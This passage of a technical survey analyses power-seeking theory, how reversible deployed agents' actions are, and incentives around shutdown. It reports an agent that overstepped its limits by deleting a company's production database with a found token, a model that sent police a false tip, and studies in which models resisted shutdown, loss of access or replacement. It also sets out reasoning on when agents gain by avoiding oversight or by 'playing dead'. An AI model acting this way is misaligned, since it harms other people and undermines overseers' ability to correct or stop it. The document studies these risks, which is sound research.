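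Here $a_t$ is the action the agent takes in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. A higher γ makes longer delays more likely. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the action helps predict the later state.

Their method, EELMA, estimates empowerment from text records of an agent's runs. It trains two scoring functions to pick out the observation that came later in a run from decoys taken from other runs. One function receives only the present observation, and the other also receives the action. The difference between their scores shows how much knowing the action helps identify the later observation. In two small text games where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates ranked states well, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by boxes had little empowerment if the boxes were immovable and much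 more if it could push them.

On WebArena, the team compared empowerment with task reward, giving less credit for slower successes. They tested four models, including GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, and 0.39 across all sites together. There was no clear relationship on the customer's side of the shop, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices.

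The model Qwen2.5-32B went to outside addresses, often the real Reddit, in about 40 per cent of its runs on the imitation forum. This gave it access to many more states and a high empowerment estimate, but didn't help with the tasks.

Tests with customer-service tools also gave mixed results. On airline tasks, larger models scored higher on empowerment and earned more reward. On retail tasks, all three models failed more than 90% of the time, and the smaller ones scored higher on empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

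### Empowerment and POWER

POWER and empowerment both concern an agent's control over the future, but they can rank states differently. Unlike POWER, the classical form of empowerment uses no rewards. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the resulting state, over all ways of choosing those actions. In a deterministic environment, this equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. The fork with four endings shows how the choice of n affects empowerment.

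| State | Empowerment over 1 step | Empowerment over 2 steps | POWER near γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| Hub | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |
| L | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |

The hub ranks above the start over one step but below it over two. Turner and colleagues object that this choice of horizon is arbitrary, and give an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

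Song and colleagues' version of empowerment avoids a fixed horizon, but it measures how an agent uses its options, not which options it has. An agent that always goes right in the fork has zero empowerment at the start, because its action is already known and so adds no information. The POWER of the start is 0.80 regardless of what that agent does.

Song and colleagues adapt a theoretical result from earlier work that links empowerment to average reward. The result assumes that rewards are spread uniformly over states and that the agent favours better actions in a particular way. Its proof also assumes that the distant future does not depend on the agent's present state or action. An irreversible choice between separate regions violates that assumption, so the proof does not apply in exactly the environments where the power-seeking theorems are most informative about an agent's first move.

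### What happens at a login

The closest test of the argument about permissions comes from Song and colleagues, who removed the automatic login from the administrator's side of the shop, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o with a memory of one previous step succeeded in 137 of 182 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never succeeded.

Typing valid login details had an average estimated mutual information of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had few invalid examples. This fits the idea that credentials open up options.

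But the case study compared successful logins with failed ones, not with ordinary clicks. On the standard version of the same site, GPT-4o's estimated empowerment averaged 0.46 bits over all its steps, higher than the score for a valid login. The two estimates come from different set-ups, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no evidence that logging in stands out from the agent's other actions. If an agent always typed the right password when it reached the form, its action would be predictable and its empowerment at that step would be zero, so the measure can miss the most reliable logins. The case study also doesn't test the argument about money and quotas.

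POWER gives a different result again for this login. Song and colleagues print the standard instructions, which include the address of the page with the passwords. In four actions, an agent could open that page, return to the form, type the username and type the password. By the k-step bound, logging in can then raise POWER by at most 0.04 at γ = 0.99, because the administrator's pages were already within reach. Taking the password page down before the agent had read it would change POWER much more.

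## Which actions of a deployed agent cannot be undone, and whose options do they close?

In a state graph, an action either has a path back to the earlier state or it doesn't. Software also allows compensation, which offsets an effect without restoring the earlier state, as a refund does. An effect is irreversible if neither exact restoration nor compensation is possible.

| | Files | Databases | Payments | Messages |
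|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Put back a saved copy of a private file | Drop a new table that nobody has used | Cancel a transfer scheduled for tomorrow | Delete an unsent draft |
| Compensation | Restore last week's copy and redo the missing edits | Drop a new table, leaving a harmless internal record behind | Cancel a ticket for a fee | Send a correction |
| Irreversible effect | Delete the only copy | Overwrite values that nobody recorded | Pay a fraudster who disappears | Reveal a secret |

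Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was fully recorded, whoever acted can write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. They add a grade between compensation and irreversibility for recoveries that need another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.

Researchers rate the reversibility of the same action differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score how well an agent could reverse a planned action, from 1 for an exact inverse to 0 for an irreversible action or an external side effect.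 How much a correction helps depends on the message. It can fix a wrong meeting time, but it does little for a patient whose medical record has gone to a stranger.

### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to call outside programs.

| Draft label | Tools |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 333 |
| Exactly restorable | 31 |
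| Compensable | 18 |
| Hard to recover | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57 per cent are in the worst class. The labels are drafts that the team wrote with AI assistance, and each reflects the broadest effect a tool can have. Sufi, a co-author, then reviewed a sample of the tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were milder. The sample included all 31 tools labelled "exactly restorable", but he gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The review suggests that the registry overstates how easily changes can be undone, but it is weak evidence because of who did it and how.

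The registry also counts each tool once, regardless of how often agents use it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two agent benchmarks. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their software would have requested permission before 1,904 of 8,761 calls (about 22 per cent). It requests permission before any call it grades compensable or worse, and 32 per cent of the tools in the registry have such grades. The benchmarks use different tools, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable.

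Zhai and colleagues summarise a set of tools by its reversibility ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse}}{\text{number of tools available}}.$$

For the registry, ρ is 364/536, or 0.68. Zhai and colleagues infer that, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n of the n actions in a run will cause unavoidable losses if the user changes the task. With this ratio, that is at least 32 of every 100 actions. The inference assumes that the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent that only reads files causes no such losses, even if it has other tools. Adding a hundred search tools would also raise ρ without making any deletion safer.

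### Undoing an action after a colleague has edited

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether undoing an agent's action preserves work done afterwards. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that compared the versions paragraph by paragraph removed only the agent's edit. When both writers had changed the same line, that procedure left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict.

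In Git, a system that records successive versions of a project, the agent saved a version, called a commit, and a contributor then saved another on top of it. The standard command for undoing the latest commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk.

The agent created a table in a SQLite database, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

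In the state graphs for the file and SQLite cases, the agent returns to exactly the state it left, so its action was reversible. The bound on POWER for reversible moves therefore guarantees that a patient agent lost almost no POWER. The bound doesn't cover the colleague's loss of an afternoon's work. Everybody would want the agent's change undone and the colleague's work kept, but the agent has never been in that state.

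These tests show that such losses can happen but do not measure how often. Each scenario used two or four short text samples on a local machine, and the second writer always started after the agent had finished.

### What rollback systems restore

Some systems save checkpoints so that an agent can go back after a mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records an agent's working context and the files in its workspace at each decision. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and the system restores both, but the agent keeps a note of what went wrong.

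An optimal agent in a deterministic graph never needs to return to an earlier state, because it doesn't make mistakes as real agents do. GPT-5.4 completed 62 per cent of 82 long engineering tasks when it could only continue from its current state. It did better with AgentRewind, which also beat starting again from scratch and having another model review each action for safety.

AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the workspace's files, such as network requests and calls to external services. These effects are also the most likely to reach other people. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate ordinary applications, which can't roll back somebody else's software either. Instead, it shows users which actions are reversible, compensable or irreversible, and lets them list facts that must stay unchanged. For example, a user who postpones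 a briefing can protect a flight booking, and a separate checker then checks the screen to confirm that the booking hasn't changed.

An agent is harder to roll back when it keeps memories, permissions and unfinished commitments from one session to the next. A mistaken memory may have influenced dozens of later decisions, and deleting it doesn't reverse any of them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to such agents and found far more research on storing and retrieving information than on correcting or removing it. It calls rollback the rarest capability.

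When some effects can be compensated, knowing which action first conflicts with a new instruction can reduce how much work an agent discards. Zhai and colleagues had a user change the task partway through jobs such as planning an event. One method undid everything from the first conflicting action onwards, and another undid everything and started again. Quality was about the same, at 3.1 and 3.2 out of 5, but the first method discarded an average of 0.8 completed actions and the second 11.4. The tools were simulated, so no real customer was affected by a cancelled booking.

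The alternative is to block hard-to-reverse actions in advance. Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service, refusing any action that scored below 0.8. Rewards rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, though four of the six models earned more on airline tasks. Rewards often fell for stronger models, and one model's average on retail tasks dropped from 0.46 to 0.21. Useful work often includes steps that nobody can fully reverse, so blocking those steps prevents some of that work.

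### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*, the agent's task concerned a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the founder's account that a single call deleted the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. In a post copied on Readwise, the founder wrote that the latest backup he could recover was three months old.

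Railway later restored all the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately and users could not undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface.

How reversible this deletion was depended on the route the agent took and on who was trying to reverse it. Neither the agent nor PocketOS could restore the volume, but Railway could. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the same call was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received.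 An employee replied that the cases were very different, because this customer had deleted data with a command inside the database and the volume was still there. A state graph based on Railway's documentation in early April would have wrongly shown no arrow back from the PocketOS deletion.

After the deletion, the agent could probably still do nearly everything it could do before, because deleting a volume doesn't cancel a token, and this token gave access to everything in the account. PocketOS and the car-rental firms lost the use of their records for more than a day. The later recovery didn't help customers who came to collect a car during the outage.

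### The agent's options and other people's

In the theorems, an irreversible move matters because it shrinks the set of states the agent can reach. The same move may be much worse for someone else, but the calculation doesn't include effects on others.

Suppose a patient coding agent can settle into any of four projects, and can permanently delete a rental firm's bookings at any time. The firm can use the bookings in three ways, and deleting them leaves only one. If all rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we measure the firm's options in the same way as the agent's, the values are as follows.

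| | Bookings intact | Bookings deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, if its goal can't depend on the bookings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent, if its goal can depend on the bookings | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Rental firm | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent starts with eight possible final states, because each project can end with the bookings intact or deleted. Deletion leaves it with four. In the first row, the two versions of each project count as the same under the agent's goal, so the agent loses nothing by deleting the bookings, but the firm's loss is the same in both rows.

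This weakens the argument that optimal agents avoid breaking things. Turner and colleagues' reasoning about the vase also applies to the bookings, since an agent that spares them now can still delete them later. But the agent may well delete them eventually. If the eight final states have independent rewards, the best state is one with the bookings deleted in half of all draws, and in those cases a patient agent eventually deletes them. A tendency to keep options open therefore delays the deletion but does not assure the firm that the bookings will survive.

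Goals that ignore the bookings offer even less protection. Suppose that deleting them saves the agent one step, perhaps by clearing an error message, and that only the final states carry reward. Every goal that ignores the bookings then favours deletion. If a share q of the possible goals depends on the bookings in the way just described, a patient agent deletes them under

$$\frac{q}{2} + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

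of the goals. That is half if every goal depends on the bookings, and 95 per cent if only a tenth do. The theorems shuffle rewards over all states, which corresponds to q = 1. An agent with the task of fixing a test environment is closer to q = 0, unless its training or instructions have also given it some concern for customers' data.

The PocketOS agent deleted the database of the company it was working for, which served nobody's purpose. Abdelwahab describes the deletion as an attempt to fix something unrelated. Since the agent wasn't carrying out an optimal plan, we can't infer from this case what optimal agents would do. But it is an example of an agent seriously damaging other people's options while keeping nearly all of its own.

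### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. The model was carrying out an automated test in which it had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it remembered a person who fitted the description and had been near a street mentioned on the page, although the page didn't describe the perpetrator.

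The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases Anthropic had found as minimal.

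Submitting the form did not reduce the model's own options, since it could still go to any other page. Waghmare and Sufi would grade the submission as irreversible, because the model intended to deliver the text to outsiders. Zhai and colleagues would probably call it compensable, since Anthropic could tell the police that the tip was false. But a detective who had spent a day looking for the witness could not recover that time.

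The tip and the PocketOS deletion also show why the grade of an action is a poor measure of its harm. Nobody could unsend the tip, but it had little effect. Railway recovered the whole database, but the outage before then disrupted several businesses. Waghmare and Sufi likewise treat severity as separate from reversibility.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have tried to discourage agents from causing such losses by subtracting a penalty from the task reward. The designer chooses the penalty's weight.

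Krakovna and colleagues proposed one such penalty, relative reachability, in 2018. It compares the present state s with a baseline state s′, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. Write $R(s;x)$ for how easily the agent can get from s to a state x. This is 1 if the agent is already there, and it is lower the longer or less certain the trip. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

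$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(0,\; R(s';x)-R(s;x)\big).$$

In the bookings example, deletion makes four of the eight final states unreachable. If we count only those eight states and ignore travel time, the penalty is 1/2. The penalty applies even if the agent's task has nothing to do with the bookings, so the agent will delete them only if the step this saves is worth more than the weighted penalty. This is an improvement over relying on the agent's own goal.

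But the measure still depends on how states are counted. If the environment also permanently records whether the agent has opened a certain page, there are sixteen final states, and opening the page rules out half of them, just as deleting the bookings does. Both actions get a penalty of 1/2, although only deleting the bookings harms anybody. A false police tip gets the same penalty as a true one, since each permanently changes the contents of an inbox. The designer has to decide which differences between states matter, and how much.

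Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions, which needn't have anything to do with the task. The agent then incurs a penalty for changing how well it could pursue them. Up to a scaling factor, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|,$$

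where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total reward the agent could get under auxiliary function i if it takes action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing.

Because the penalty uses an absolute value, it applies when the agent gains ability as well as when it loses it. Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, each with a value from 0 to 1, and only one requires the bookings. If deleting the bookings reduces that goal's value from 1 to 0, the penalty is 0.1. An action that lets the agent do 0.3 better on all ten goals has a penalty of 0.3, three times as much. The method therefore addresses power-seeking more directly than careless damage. It wouldn't necessarily deter an agent from picking up a token already on the machine, as the PocketOS agent did, because the agent could still pick it up after doing nothing for one step.

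The penalty measures changes in the agent's own abilities, so it protects other people only where their options overlap with the agent's. If none of the ten goals requires the bookings, deleting them incurs no penalty. Sending the police tip would also have incurred a penalty close to zero under most auxiliary goals, because it hardly changed what the model could do next. A designer can protect the bookings by adding a goal that depends on them, but must know in advance that they matter, much as users of Yang and colleagues' system must list the facts they want to preserve.

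## Is switching off a deployed agent like entering a terminal state?

In the theorems, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so the corollary about resting states implies that the agent has a reason to avoid it under most goals. Stopping a language-model agent is less definite. The agent consists of a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a running process, a transcript, some permissions and perhaps a store of memories, and someone can remove any one of these and leave the rest.

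### What stops, and what can start again

| What happens | What can resume | Who decides | Other copies of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes its task | The same agent, with a new task | The user | Continue |
| The user closes the session | The conversation, if the software saved it | The user | Continue |
| An operator stops the process | The work, from the last saved point | The operator | Continue, unless the operator stops them too |
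| An administrator revokes a permission | The agent never stops, but needs the permission back to regain its options | Whoever controls the account | Continue, with any access of their own |
| The developer retires the model | The model, if the developer kept its weights | The developer | Stop on the developer's service, but may run elsewhere |
| Somebody deletes the weights | Nothing, unless a copy exists | Whoever holds the weights | Continue only where another copy exists |

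Only the last row comes close to a terminal state. Some software splits the middle rows further. In the system that *L3M* (2026) describes, retiring an agent removes its authority, so nothing can run as that agent again. It also retires any agents below it. The retired agent's memory disappears only in a later step. An operator can also start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, with no more authority than the original had. Ding and colleagues found that newer infrastructure can restart an agent from saved state quickly and with little overhead.

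Retirement can also be partial. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept the model available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The developer doesn't always decide whether a deployed model stays available. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reports that the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully settles when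 a stopped system may resume.

Switching off one copy of an agent doesn't stop the work if other copies are still running. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the agent and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

### What a restart is worth

Suppose that an agent earns nothing while it is off, and that at each step somebody restarts it with probability p. Write V for the value of its situation on restart and W for the value of being off. After one step the agent is either on again or still off, so

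$$W = \gamma\big[pV + (1-p)W\big], \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad W = \frac{p\gamma}{1-(1-p)\gamma}\,V .$$

The fraction in front of V is the share of value that the agent keeps.

| Chance of restart per step | Average wait | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 steps | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 100 steps | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 steps | 1% | 9% | 50% |

The agent keeps about half when the average wait is 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is roughly how far ahead it cares about. For any fixed p above zero, the share it keeps approaches 100 per cent as γ approaches 1. So being off is least like a terminal state for a very patient agent, the kind the shutdown corollary describes.

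In the fork with four endings, let L be the off state, and suppose that at each step an agent in L has probability p of being restarted and returned to the start. If the best ending on the right is worth 0.9 per step, the start is worth about 88 units at γ = 0.99. An agent that goes left loses all 88 if L is permanent, about 80 if p = 0.001, and about 9 if p = 0.1. It prefers to go right in each case, but the longest delay it would accept to prevent the shutdown is 10 steps if p = 0.1 and 240 steps if p = 0.001. It would accept any delay to prevent a permanent shutdown.

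This assumes that the agent's goal is the same after the restart. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the goal stays the same, and an agent with a changed goal does nothing for the old one, the 91 per cent falls to 45. Given its current goal, an agent may therefore have more reason to avoid a short interruption for retraining than a much longer pause that leaves the goal unchanged.

The goal must also extend beyond the session. An agent whose only goal is to finish a task in the current session gains nothing from a restart next week, though it also loses nothing if it is shut down after finishing the task.

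If the agent's goal concerns the world, another copy may pursue it just as well. Suppose a copy resumes the work ten steps after the shutdown. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the original's goal then keeps about 90 per cent of its value, even if nobody ever restarts the original. Whether the copies count as one agent or eighteen affects this calculation only if the goal depends on that distinction.

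### How much the off state pays

The calculation gives the off state a reward of zero, whereas Turner and colleagues let a goal reward shutdown at every step for ever, like any other terminal state. Restarts make goals that favour being off harder to achieve. If somebody restarts the agent with probability p at each step, an agent that always goes left spends only 1/(1 + p) of its time at L. For p = 0.1, a very patient agent prefers the right branch for 81 per cent of reward draws, compared with 75 per cent when L is permanent. Slightly more goals therefore favour staying on, although far less reward is at stake for most of them. The corollary no longer covers L, because the agent cannot stay there indefinitely.

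Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count the reward for shutdown once, when the agent enters the shutdown state. They mainly wanted to answer the objection that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. They consider only training-compatible goals, meaning reward functions under which everything the agent does in its training situations is optimal. For example, if an agent learns to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin is always at the far end, its behaviour fits the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end equally well.

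The agent then meets a new situation, where one of the available actions shuts it down. The proof has three steps:

- Rewards on states that the agent never visited in training don't affect whether a goal fits the training. One can swap them and still have a training-compatible goal.
- Take a goal under which shutdown is optimal, and swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can reach and keep revisiting. If the agent's expected discounted number of visits to that state is above 1, shutdown is no longer optimal, because the agent can collect the larger reward repeatedly.
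- If n states meet this condition, there are n such swaps. As in the fork, at least n/(n + 1) of the reshuffled versions therefore avoid shutdown.

The number n grows as the agent discounts future reward less. A state that the agent reaches after k steps and then never leaves meets the condition if $\gamma^{k-1}/(1-\gamma) > 1$. The agent can therefore take up to 22 steps to reach such a state at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 at γ = 0.99.

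In the plain fork at γ = 0.9, n is 3, so the theorem guarantees a share of three quarters. On the same graph, the actual share depends on how rewards are assigned. It is 99.97 per cent with independent uniform rewards, compared with about 67 per cent when L gives a reward at every step. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the off state a reward of zero forever, and under that rule every draw favours the right branch. If the rewards on the right were all negative, every draw would favour shutdown.

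None of these rules suits a software agent very well, because its goal may depend on things that outlast it. For example, a report the agent has delivered stays delivered after someone closes the session.

### What a deployed agent does to the theorem

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible goals, although real training favours some of these over others. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent is patient enough for at least one recurring state to count. They list these as simplifying assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them.

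The theorem also requires that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state from training. This condition and the need for recurring states are hard for a language-model agent to satisfy together. If its state is the whole transcript, it never returns to a training state from a new situation. But no state recurs either, because a transcript only grows, so n is 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. If its state is just the current screen or folder, the agent can revisit states, but it will often reach screens it also saw in training.

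Shutdown itself must be new to the agent. That is plausible if shutdown means deleting the weights, but false if it means finishing a task, since a language model ends responses repeatedly during training. Training a model to comply with requests to stop makes that kind of shutdown familiar too, and goals that would have led the model to refuse during training are then no longer compatible with its training.

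### Shutdown as a set of safe states

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) replaces the single shutdown state with a set of "safe states" that the agent can never leave. The modeller chooses the set, which might contain only states where the agent shut down within five minutes, or only those where it shut down without first creating other agents elsewhere. The second choice excludes shutdowns where the agent has already copied itself elsewhere, though the researchers concede that the agents it creates may be hard to count in practice.

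In this model, reaching a safe state ends the run. People can then decide what to do next and start a new run, but the agent's calculation doesn't include restarts. That works if the agent's goal ends with the run, but if the goal extends beyond it, the model omits the value that p measures.

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down in testing will also do so in a slightly different environment. Suppose every policy within ε of optimal in the test environment reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches one in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it "plays dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles a safe one but has an exit.

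In the fork, suppose that L is safe, and add a twin of L from which the agent has a one-in-a-million chance per step of returning to the start. By the restart formula, at γ = 0.99 this exit gives the twin only about 0.01 per cent of the start's value. The two states are almost interchangeable for the agent, but if it keeps choosing the twin, it never reaches a safe state. This tiny change to the graph is therefore enough to stop an agent that previously always shut down from ever doing so.

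For language models, they prove a different result that needs no reward function. The state includes a numerical representation of the model's input, and the policy is the model itself. The result bounds how fast the probability of not shutting down can rise as inputs become less similar to those in testing. Their standard is lenient in that an agent still counts as safe if it resists for a while and shuts down later.

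### Human override as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reaches a conclusion about shutdown without counting goals. People can stop, limit or redirect an agent at any time. If a goal takes time to achieve, that possibility reduces how much of it the agent can expect to achieve, from X to

$$X - v\ell,$$

where v is the probability that people intervene and ℓ is the expected loss if they do. As long as ℓ is positive and stays the same, a lower v is better for the agent, whatever the goal is.

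ℓ reflects how final a shutdown is. In the example where the start is worth 88 units, a 10 per cent chance of permanent shutdown reduces the agent's expected value by 8.8 units. The same chance of a shutdown with p = 0.1 reduces it by 0.9. An operator can therefore weaken agents' incentive to resist shutdown by usually restarting them, without shutting them down any less often.

Clark calls his claim nearly analytic once its conditions are attached, and they are demanding. It doesn't cover goals that an agent can delegate, or achieve by starting a process that runs without it. It also excludes goals that cannot be satisfied unless humans are alive and doing well. (Clark argues that such a goal still leaves an agent with a possible reason to influence its overseers, who are a tiny part of the population whose welfare it values.)

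Above all, the agent must expect no benefit from being overridden. If it expects overseers to catch its mistakes, an override can leave it better off: a pause that loses it 9 units is worth having if it prevents an error that would lose it 30. An agent that is unsure of its goal may also do better by deferring to people. So human override sets back a wide range of goals only among agents that see nothing to learn or gain from it, and Clark acknowledges that people disagree about how common such agents are. Even these agents may lose less by complying than by doing anything about the override.

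### Tests that varied whether shutdown was final

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. A simulated person leaves a decision about an agent's own future to the agent, and a fixed rule checks whether the outcome that person needs happens. In twelve of the scenarios, the agent expects permanent deletion. Across 15 models, the agent resisted and the needed outcome did not happen in 24 per cent of runs. The figure fell to 12 per cent when the researchers replaced deletion with a restricted mode in which the agent kept its configuration and data. This was the largest effect of the eight features they varied. It differed greatly between models, from a drop of 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to almost no change for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

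The direction of the drop is consistent with the restart calculation, but the change made the consequence milder as well as less permanent, because an agent in restricted mode is still running. A cleaner test would switch the agent off in both versions and vary only its chance of being turned on again later.

Earlier results conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that Schlatter and colleagues found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased resistance in models that already resisted, while Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents took a shortcut that broke the rules. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) cites a follow-up to the work by Schlatter and colleagues, in which resistance disappeared after a DeepMind team told three models that it would wipe them and replace them with a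 more capable system. That message also gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which may have mattered more than its permanence.

The reasons agents gave in the tests by Zhang and colleagues help to explain the conflict. When agents faced restriction instead of deletion, the share of all runs in which an agent resisted and cited its own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which it resisted and cited its task stayed at 12 per cent. The share citing the task halved when the researchers made the work less likely to fail without the agent. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the pattern fits the calculation for a copy that takes over, because if the agent's goal is to get the task done, it does not matter who does it.

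Agents also resisted more often when other people would suffer an irreversible loss. They resisted in 10 per cent of runs when the decision was to uninstall themselves and delete their memory, and in 54 per cent when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes.

Resistance was most common, at 69 per cent, when agents were asked to give up access or computing resources. Requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine types of decision. An agent that loses access keeps running with fewer options, so a model of shutdown as one terminal state does not cover the case that produced the most resistance. The ranking is rough, since two of the nine types had only two scenarios each.

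Models also respond to whether a replacement is described as a continuation of the old model. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. They counted how often a model favoured whichever system it was playing. Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model reduced this rate from 77 to 68 per cent in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33 to 17 per cent in another. The second drop is hard to interpret because that version's baseline had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The test measured recommendations about replacement and involved no actual shutdown.

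*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of work in progress and gave seven models a way to verify who had sent each request. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one software benchmark, 3.6 per cent on another and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The six requests gave different reasons for stopping, and none mentioned whether the agent would run again. In all three settings, models complied most often when the team that had asked for the work had cancelled it.

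## What changes when the agent is trained and cannot see its whole environment?

An optimal policy can use any arrow in the true state graph, including those no real agent could find. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that the buyer has the power to win. In an appendix, they therefore adapt POWER to agents that don't act optimally.

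### Options that an agent cannot find

In their example, the agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions, a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. From the start, half of the actions lead to a left-hand state and half to a right-hand state. On the left, half lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. On the right, one action leads to ending 3, another leads to ending 4, and all the others lead to ending 5. If the agent tries actions at random, it soon discovers endings 1, 2 and 5, but it has practically no chance of discovering 3 or 4.

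The revised measure replaces the optimal policy with the best policy that the agent knows about. Write pol(R, γ) for that policy under reward function R, and s′ for the state that its first action leads to. Then

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\big].$$

For a patient agent and independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, the values are as follows.

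| What the agent knows | Start | Left-hand state | Right-hand state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except how to reach endings 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

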